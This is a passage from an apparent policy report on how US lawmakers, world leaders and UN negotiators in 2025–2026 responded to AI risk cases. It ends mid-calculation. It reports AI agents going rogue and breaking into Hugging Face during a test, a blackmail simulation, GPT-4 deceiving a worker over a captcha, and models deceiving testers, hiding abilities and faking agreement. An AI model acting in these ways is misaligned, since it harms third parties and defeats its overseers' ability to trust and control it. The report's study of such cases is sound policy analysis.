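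They made seven requests, including for a plan to handle a flood of newly discovered flaws, early access to such models for trusted defenders, and preparations in case somebody stole one. They gave the director 30 days to brief their staff and 45 to reply in writing.

This letter is the best evidence in the congressional record that members knew what a case did and did not show, although aides or outside experts may have written much of it. It relies on Anthropic's own publications for the model's abilities, because few outsiders could check those abilities. The members do not ask for talks with other governments. They mention China as a likely thief and close by hoping to preserve American leadership in AI.

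Others in Congress drew narrower lessons. A letter of 7 May published by Senate Democrats (2026) criticized Homeland Security for having no effective plan to help state and local governments defend themselves. A group that included Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, worried that the Pentagon couldn't use Mythos at all. His office explained that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and so could not test its own systems with a tool that private companies already had. Having learned of a dangerous capability, these members wanted their own government to have access to it.

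### After the Hugging Face attack

Legislators responded faster and more angrily to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The leaders of a House cybersecurity panel, one from each party, asked for a briefing as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*. They wanted to know how the models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. In a letter released by Representative Casar's office, members of the House also demanded that OpenAI publish its logs and answer detailed questions by 24 August.

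OpenAI replied a week late to the first letter from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. In a second letter, which his office also published, Casar called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs and had pointed him to its blog post, a conference talk and the outside researchers' report, all of which were already public. Casar could do little about it, because a company does not have to answer a letter from an individual member of Congress.

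Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more power, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that he was opening an investigation and wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with internal documents. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because it had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its report.

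Hawley had evidently read about the case closely. As another reason for acting, he cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. CyberScoop quoted him saying the investigation would cover claims of existential risk as well as the hack. The hack gave him something he could investigate, since a committee can demand documents about a break-in far more easily than about a forecast.

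Casar took the attack as proof that the companies needed stricter rules. Senators who agreed with him on the facts used one part of it to warn against rules that make American models less useful. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help with much of the work. The senators cited this in August when they objected to how the government was restricting access to American models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), they warned that customers who found American AI unreliable might switch to Chinese systems.

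Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, from opposite parties, cited the attack when they announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. Bernie Sanders and Casar promised a permanent ban on superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House had only a week to act before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

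In the Senate, most hopes for an AI safety bill rested on talks between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce a bill within a week, and that people close to the talks thought no other could pass before 2027. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a deal still seemed far off.

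### Incidents, elections and lobbying

The Hugging Face attack may not have persuaded Congress, although Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, seem at first to be evidence that it did. They led the House's AI task force in 2024, before anything comparable had happened. In 2023 Lieu had been "freaked out" by the most advanced models and had called for regulation, but in 2024 he told Politico that fear of such models was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was supposed to stop. Obernolte called licences for these models "the wrong path" and said the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots".

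Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte a graduate degree in AI, so neither was ignorant of the technology. But they lacked a specific harm to legislate against, and Lieu's question was a reasonable one to ask people who wanted a law. On 23 July 2026, Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

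The dates weaken this story. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of their wider AI package on 4 June, six weeks before anyone disclosed the attack (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, so Obernolte had not simply begun to favour stricter regulation. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so he had no time to write it in response. Lieu was already among the members most concerned about AI safety in the blogger's January count.

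At least some of the July bills were therefore under way before the attack, though the attack gave their sponsors a better argument for them. Mythos Preview could still have influenced the June draft, since Obernolte and Trahan both signed the letter about it in May. But the record cannot show what they would have proposed without Mythos Preview.

By September, several things were pushing lawmakers to act. A departing Anthropic researcher's warning had gone viral, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development. Gold reported that the resignation had made some lawmakers pay attention when the Senate bill was already being prepared. LaCasse, relying on that report, made the stronger claim that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Cruz described the bill as a response to biological and nuclear threats, which were unrelated to Hugging Face.

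The election probably mattered more than any of these to the number of proposals. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants a special House committee on AI, said that AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. That figure is a poor measure of fear of rogue agents, because it also includes people who were angry about a data centre near their home. Public pressure can explain why members wanted to be seen acting on AI, but the attack is the obvious reason Gottheimer and Lawler chose to write a bill about monitoring agents.

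Lobbying helps to explain the earlier inaction. In 2024 lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of progress on AI laws to the industry's lobbying, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Obernolte's doubts that year followed months of conversations with IBM and its allies. The industry's political funding has grown since. Sludge's *AI boom on K Street* (2026) reported that one political fund, backed heavily by OpenAI's president, had $125 million for the 2026 elections. That fund had already spent money against a candidate who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Groups funded by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million. But by September OpenAI itself was asking Congress for safety legislation, so the companies were no longer all lobbying for the same thing.

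Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, shows the clearest sign of having changed his mind. In January the blogger classed him as worried only about losing to China. In October he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. The attack is a plausible reason for the change, though he was speaking a month before an election.

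Some members have also tried to prepare better for the next incident. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an AI failure and tell the rest of Congress. If this works, members will depend less on what the company involved chooses to publish.

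### A comparison with Canada

Canada's parliament has gone further than the US Congress towards demanding an international agreement. Its committees have heard from ControlAI, and dozens of its parliamentarians publicly support negotiating a verified ban on superintelligence. At the US hearing in June 2025, Moulton had to fit the subject into a few minutes of questions about China.

Canada has less to lose from a ban than the United States, but its committees also heard from campaigners who wanted one. The American committee heard about the blackmail simulation from a co-founder of the company that ran it, who instead recommended export controls on China, more government testing and faster use of AI by federal agencies. We therefore can't tell whether the legislators responded differently because of their countries' interests or because of what they were told. Having the same witnesses testify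 in both countries would be a better test.

### Three bills pending in December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

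| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

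The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these proposals because it began in an internal test and, according to Lau and colleagues, one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering it. Evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

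The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack were just over three months apart.

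Obernolte, whose name was on the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version, which leaves Maloy as the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

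## What heads of state and government have said about AI risk

No pollster is known to have surveyed presidents or prime ministers about AI, so outsiders have to infer what they know from speeches, interviews and aides' accounts of conversations. None of these is very reliable. Speechwriters draft the speeches, and aides usually want their boss to look good. A leader who describes a case in public has at least heard of it, but leaders may know much more than they say, because intelligence agencies also brief them in secret. A president may have seen a detailed assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, and never mentioned it.

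### Mentions of AI at the UN

Each September, nearly every UN member state sends someone to give a prepared speech in the General Assembly's week-long "general debate". In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that when he raised AI there in 2017, only two other leaders used the term, according to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, an online collection of excerpts. The 2023 debate was the first after the launch of ChatGPT, and Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, found AI in 39 of the speeches, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*. In 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

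| Debate | Speeches that mentioned AI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3, including Guterres's own | Guterres |
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman |
| 2023 | 39 | Diplo |
| 2025 | no known total | |
| 2026 | 128 | Rahman |

The figures for 2025 are incomplete. Global Issues' *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness* (2025) gives the number of speakers as 194, and Digital Watch listed 12 countries under the heading of AI on the fourth day alone.

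Three different people or groups produced these numbers, probably by different methods, but that can't explain such a large rise. The rise has also spread beyond rich countries. UN staff analysed 178 speeches from 2023 and found AI among the most mentioned concerns only in the group made up of Western Europe, North America and a few others (UN Geneva, *AI reveals world’s top 3 universal concerns*). That group has about 30 members, so most of the 128 delegations in 2026 must have come from elsewhere.

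Rahman's figure is about two-thirds of the 194 delegations that spoke. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports two similar figures, a preliminary "more than 60%" from Rahman's spokesperson and a count of 122 countries from a separate analysis. Rahman's claim that more delegations raised AI than climate change is doubtful, because the spokesperson said nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate.

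Many of these speakers were ministers or ambassadors. 尚 (2026), in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, a Chinese report on the closing session, gives the number of heads of state and government as 113, which leaves 81 other speakers. Even if all 81 mentioned AI, the number of leaders who did so would be at least:

128 − 81 = 47

The true number is therefore between 47 and 113. Leaders who mentioned AI were not necessarily worried about it. In 2025, Samoa wanted AI to help with the switch to clean energy, and Greece promised its pupils AI teaching assistants.

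### Dangers and cases in the speeches

Nobody appears to have counted how many speeches name a specific danger or incident. By a rough count of the 2023 collection, which has passages from about 25 speeches, about half the speakers named a particular kind of harm, most often disinformation or autonomous weapons. The others spoke of risk or misuse in general. Somalia's prime minister, for example, called the threats from new technologies "new and terrifying" without saying what they were.

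Two speakers went much further. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, warned that self-taught machines could end up controlling humans, and said the leading nations had to deal with this together even though they compete. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that the creators of advanced AI cannot explain why it does what it does, and listed misalignment among its main risks. In support, he cited the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that ControlAI now shows to lawmakers. Malta's speaker, by contrast, blamed "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" for making people afraid of the future.

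Only Gabriel Boric, the president of Chile, told a specific story. A mother had gone to the police because boys at her daughter's school had used AI to make pornographic images of the girl and shared them. The harm is real, and the story is probably easier to remember than anything else said about AI that week. But the boys caused the harm and the AI did what they asked, so the story would not have helped anyone understand a system that acts against its users' wishes. OpenAI had already reported an example of that kind in March 2023, in which GPT-4, during a test, got a human worker to solve a captcha by claiming to have poor eyesight.

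Speakers in 2025 had more cases to choose from, including the blackmail simulation, but Digital Watch's summary of the fourth day contains no AI incidents. Greece listed damage to children's mental health, disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Bahrain called for an international convention on AI, and Côte d'Ivoire for binding universal standards. Both asked for binding rules without citing a case, so a government evidently does not need detailed knowledge to want a treaty. Neither country has a leading AI company, and they would give up little under a convention.

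Digital Watch also reported that Ukraine compared the need for rules on AI weapons to the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky knew that danger firsthand because Ukraine was fighting a war with drones. Leaders seem to be most specific about AI when it affects something they already deal with, as finance ministers were with Mythos Preview.

The 2026 UN General Assembly debate opened two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that on the first day, President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to be able to audit AI models instead of relying on a few private companies, and to compete in building them. Brazil's President Lula accused technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries". Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried that AI would deepen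 inequality. Xinhua quoted none of them on the Hugging Face attack, but news agencies print only a few lines of each speech, so it may have left out such remarks.

Judging by the speeches, most governments are at the first level of awareness, meaning they have heard that AI may be dangerous. Quite a few can also name a type of harm, such as "cyberattacks" or "disinformation", but this is less useful than naming a specific case because it gives a treaty drafter very little to define.

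### What moved Biden

President Joe Biden told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that people should govern AI and not be governed by it. About six weeks later, he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US government.

Bruce Reed, then President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had been struck by AI-generated images of himself and his dog, and by hearing that a few seconds of someone's voice are enough to fake a whole conversation. The two men had also spent an evening at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about if he wasn't worried already.

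The film probably did not cause the order, since Biden had met AI researchers and company heads months earlier and his staff were already working on the policy. The voice cloning is closer to a risk example because it is real and Biden could hear it himself, although it again concerns what people do with AI. On the four levels, there is no public sign that Biden knew of a documented case of misalignment when he acted. An impression was enough for a domestic order that he could sign alone, and President Trump revoked it just as easily on his first day back in office. For a treaty, Biden would have had to persuade other governments and two-thirds of the Senate.

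### Vance and *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance appears to have read more about loss of control than most leaders. In May 2025 he told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published the month before. In it, competition with China pushes an American company to hand its research over to AI systems that turn out to be deceiving it.

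Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so reading it does not put Vance on the second level, which requires a real case. He understood the argument that such cases are supposed to support, but still could not say that he would act on it. He hesitated because of China, not because he doubted the danger, which supports the view that conflicting interests are the main obstacle. But this is only one answer in a long interview, and reading a scenario doesn't mean believing it. Three months earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

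To answer his question about China, Vance needed some way of knowing whether China had paused, and a better explanation of how AI systems come to deceive people would not have provided one.

### The Politburo's study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. At these regular sessions, an expert lectures the leadership and Xi Jinping then gives instructions. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave this lecture.

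According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities along with unprecedented risks and challenges. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Much of the rest of the summary dealt with making China self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. It contains no example of an AI system behaving dangerously. The Party did not publish the lecture.

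On the public evidence, the Politburo is on the first level, although Zheng may have described many cases to it. The format is impressive because the whole leadership of a major AI power heard the same lecture, which ControlAI has not managed with any cabinet. But a well-attended briefing need not lead to restraint. Xi concluded from this one both that China should guard against AI's dangers and that it should catch up.

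### Trump and biological weapons

In his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump offered to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. He proposed to do this with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what the system would examine or who would run it.

Trump acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, but he described only a biological danger at length. He blamed reckless experiments abroad for the pandemic and treated AI mainly as a means of inspection. Based on this speech, he is no higher than the first level on AI risk.

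The next day, at a Security Council debate, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center, a think tank. The two positions need not conflict. The US gave up biological weapons in 1969, so stricter enforcement of that ban would mostly bind other countries, while rules on advanced AI would bind American companies first. In 2026 Trump told the Assembly that the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

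### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump's government refuses global rules, so any agreement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is most likely to come from direct talks. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". A month earlier, Bessent had called in the heads of the big banks over Mythos Preview. That danger was easy to raise in Beijing because neither government wants criminals to have such a tool, and keeping it from them doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.

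In September, on the Sunday before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent disclosed a more specific proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Xi did not attend that week's UN debate, but at the White House he said AI's development must always be "under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

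The summit produced two short written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

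Neither the US nor China explained what counts as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly talked about the new name.

Specialists were already suggesting definitions of an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo proposed that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country should trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but would probably fail Chan's, because the agents closed no hospital and caused no comparable damage. This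 makes the attack a useful risk example, because someone who knew about it could use it to make negotiators choose between the two definitions.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Until then, a government might have nothing to pass on. A reporting rule still would not have produced an immediate warning about Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know at first that its own models were responsible.

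### The agreement on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, both quote the interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

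- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The third version would allow this because a human launched the operation, but the first would forbid it because the drones make military decisions without anyone's involvement. The difference matters in practice because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

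No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A written text might have settled which version the leaders meant. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

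Biden and Xi had reached a better agreement two years earlier. In Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that the White House put this in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The Lima agreement created no legal duty and no way to verify compliance. But it covered one specific decision, and both governments put it in writing, so outsiders can at least tell what would violate it. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more but is weaker than a declaration.

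### Concern without terms

In September Trump called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", but by November, after Shenzhen, he was speaking of "joint guardrails", without saying what they were, and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd reported that Trump would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump also told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins".

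Ignorance alone may not explain this vagueness. Trump named no incident in any of these remarks, and a president who thinks catastrophe is a hoax has little reason to work out the terms of an agreement to prevent it. But the people who help him negotiate know more. Bessent had dealt with Mythos Preview since April and had proposed the notification system himself, so he was probably among the best-informed people in the American delegation. Yet when asked in November how the United States could both limit military AI and win the race, he treated the danger as a reason to go faster. He said, "We must stay ahead", and argued that leading American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

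Trump gave much the same reason in September for refusing to share American advances. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". A leader who thinks this way will see any Chinese safety proposal as an attempt to catch up, however good the evidence behind it. Xi has repeatedly called for human control, but he has not publicly said what China would stop doing or let others inspect, so his calls don't show whether that suspicion is right.

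Expressing general concern has been useful to both leaders because it satisfies a worried public and requires nothing of them. Specific terms would require each to give something up and would let the other complain about a breach. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

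Still, conflicting interests do not explain every omission. Defining an AI incident would not slow either country down, and both have already agreed to report incidents to each other. The lack of a definition may have more to do with how little attention the leaders gave the subject. A short, accurate account of the Hugging Face attack could help their officials write one.

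## What UN negotiators hear and put on the agenda

Presidents may make an agreement on AI possible, but ambassadors, ministers and their staff would have to write it, probably at the UN if the agreement is global. These negotiators are easier to study than leaders in one respect, because the UN broadcasts many of their meetings and publishes transcripts. Anyone can compare what experts told the delegates with what the delegates then chose to discuss.

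### The Security Council's debates

The UN Security Council first met to discuss AI in July 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of the experts who briefed it, and two years later he answered questions in Congress about the blackmail simulation. At the 2023 meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. In December 2024 the Council heard from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who rejects warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

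President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the largest debate, which began on 24 September 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres and Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he was one of the people best placed to explain to the Council what tests of AI systems have found.

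Governments mostly talked about weapons, which fall within the Council's remit. Guterres wanted people to keep authority over life-and-death decisions. Lee and David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, called for formal controls on military AI. The debate was so popular that it ran into a third day, when Türkiye's deputy foreign minister warned of both "unintended mistakes" and misuse, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025).

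Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, did name a case, the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another for the first time. Pakistan fought in that conflict, so his account is not neutral. His example also concerns what a state chose to do with its weapons, not systems that disobey their operators. But it suggests that diplomats will cite a case when it has happened to their own country.

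Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, delivered the American refusal of global governance described earlier. In Geneva the following July, ministers from China and France instead argued at length for a central UN role. China's industry minister called the UN the primary channel for governing AI. He said every country had an equal right to develop the technology and promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to do it. France's AI minister listed five priorities: protecting children online, reflecting the world's languages, fighting disinformation, limiting environmental damage and supporting open-source models.

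Each of the three countries can veto a Council resolution, so the American position is enough to stop the Council from setting binding rules on AI. Ignorance is a poor explanation for that position, because most of the leading AI companies are American and few governments have better access to the facts.

### Cases in a UN agency's own report

Delegates could read about cases of AI deception and blackmail in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms and digital technology.

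The report also covers a day of AI governance talks that ITU held in Geneva on 10 July 2025, during a summit that drew people from 169 countries. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) reports that at one session that day, Brian Tse, head of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, named possible loss of control as one of four main risks from advanced AI, along with misuse, accidents and harm to society as a whole.

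So the information was available to delegates a year before the Global Dialogue, though that doesn't show that many of them learned it. A summit of that size has dozens of sessions, and a diplomat who covers AI along with trade or telecoms may never open a long technical report.

### How the Global Dialogue was set up

The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue in New York the day after the Security Council debate began, and governments held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

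The Assembly had partly settled the agenda in advance. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, it asked governments to discuss AI governance with the aim of closing digital divides and advancing the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and education. The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI. Guterres reminded delegates of this in his opening speech, then pointed out that the same models and chips were already being used on the battlefield.

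The programme, which eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part, divided the discussions into themes:

1. AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural, linguistic and technical effects.
2. Closing the divides between countries through training, access and digital infrastructure.
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
4. Human rights.

The sessions on opportunities and on divides ran at the same time, so a country that had sent one person had to choose between them. The safety session also covered "interoperability", which here means making different countries' rules compatible, so dangerous AI behaviour was at most half of one of the four themes.

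### The Secretary-General's priorities

Guterres opened by warning about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the loss of a shared sense of truth. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first morning, he said AI systems were acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. He then gave governments four priorities.

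- **Safety.** He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. He spent longer on children, for whom he proposed a pledge. Companies would have to prove that a system is safe before children can use it, stop it from producing sexual images of them, and connect a child in distress to a person.
- **Human rights.** Machines may inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but people must make them.
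- **Capacity.** More than 20 states had nominated centres for a new training network, and he would soon propose a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power.
- **Transparency.** By this he meant the environment. He wanted AI companies to publish their use of carbon, water and land.

Guterres made an important call for ways to verify the risks of advanced systems, but he gave no example of a system that had deceived or disobeyed its developers. He also did not use the heading of transparency to ask companies to disclose escapes from tests. The only harms he described in detail were to children, including deception by machines that pose as their friends.

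Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke next and, unusually for the chair of a body, suggested that its members might not understand the subject. She asked "how many policymakers, aside from the handful of experts, really understand" what was happening with AI, including autonomous agents.

### What the Scientific Panel told delegates

The Scientific Panel then presented its first report. The Panel's 40 members, whom Guterres described as independent of any government or company, had written it in about six weeks. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, co-chair the Panel. Ressa said that all 40 members had to agree on every finding, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report makes no policy recommendations because the Panel leaves those to governments.

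Even so, the Panel says that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UN Geneva's *AI Governance*. Bengio told delegates that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow instructions or laws. He said that in tests, leading models had deceived people, recognised that they were being tested, hidden their abilities and pretended to agree with their testers. Another member listed loss of control among the ways AI systems fail to behave as intended, and cited research in which up to 84% of attacks on AI coding agents had succeeded.

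Ressa wanted delegates to picture the people affected, and gave three examples:

- In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
- An advanced model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, a highly secure operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This matches Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, though Ressa did not name the model.
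- A 14-year-old boy died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he call for help.

These examples are well chosen for ministers because each one is short, real and easy to repeat. But none involves a system deceiving its developers or escaping their control. Bengio covered that danger without naming a model, a company or an experiment, so an attentive delegate would have learned that models have deceived people in tests but couldn't have named one of those tests. The presentation could take someone to the second of the four levels of awareness on cybersecurity or chatbots, but only to the first on misalignment.

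Later that morning delegates heard from Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had briefed the Security Council alongside Clark in 2023. He said his team had asked language models questions about widely agreed ethical principles, and the models answered about 98% correctly. When the researchers worded each question 100 different ways, the score fell to 58%. The drop is a reason for negotiators not to rely on a single test to show whether a model is safe.

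Every delegate had the Panel's evidence to hand, since the organisers had put a copy of the report on each chair.

### What governments chose to say

After the scientists, 29 speakers addressed the plenary for governments or groups of governments. A count of their statements by subject gives this result:

| Subject | Statements, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Development, access or capacity | about 26 |
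| Protecting children | 5 |
| Loss of control of AI systems | 0 |
| A specific incident | 0 |

A statement can appear in more than one row. The first row is approximate because some speakers mentioned skills or access only briefly.

Some came close to discussing control of AI. Georgia's president spoke of preventing "existential risks" and of aligning AI with human values, but he feared losing control of language and culture. Eswatini's prime minister described the problem fairly well without using the usual term, saying that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside human authority. Lebanon's technology minister mentioned "AI models gone wild". Luxembourg's prime minister thought superintelligence might come next and would support binding rules where voluntary principles fail. None of them said what had led them to worry.

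Other speakers backed their arguments about access with figures. The head of Libya's presidential council said that Africa has fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Costa Rica's science minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, attract just 1% of global investment in AI. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI.

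The United States was not among the 29. The first eight statements on the second afternoon, from the EU and seven countries, also named no incident, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Thailand's minister did ask whether countries could embrace AI "while remaining in control".

A zero in the table is informative even with so few statements. If each speaker had a 10% chance of naming an incident, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 29 would do so is:

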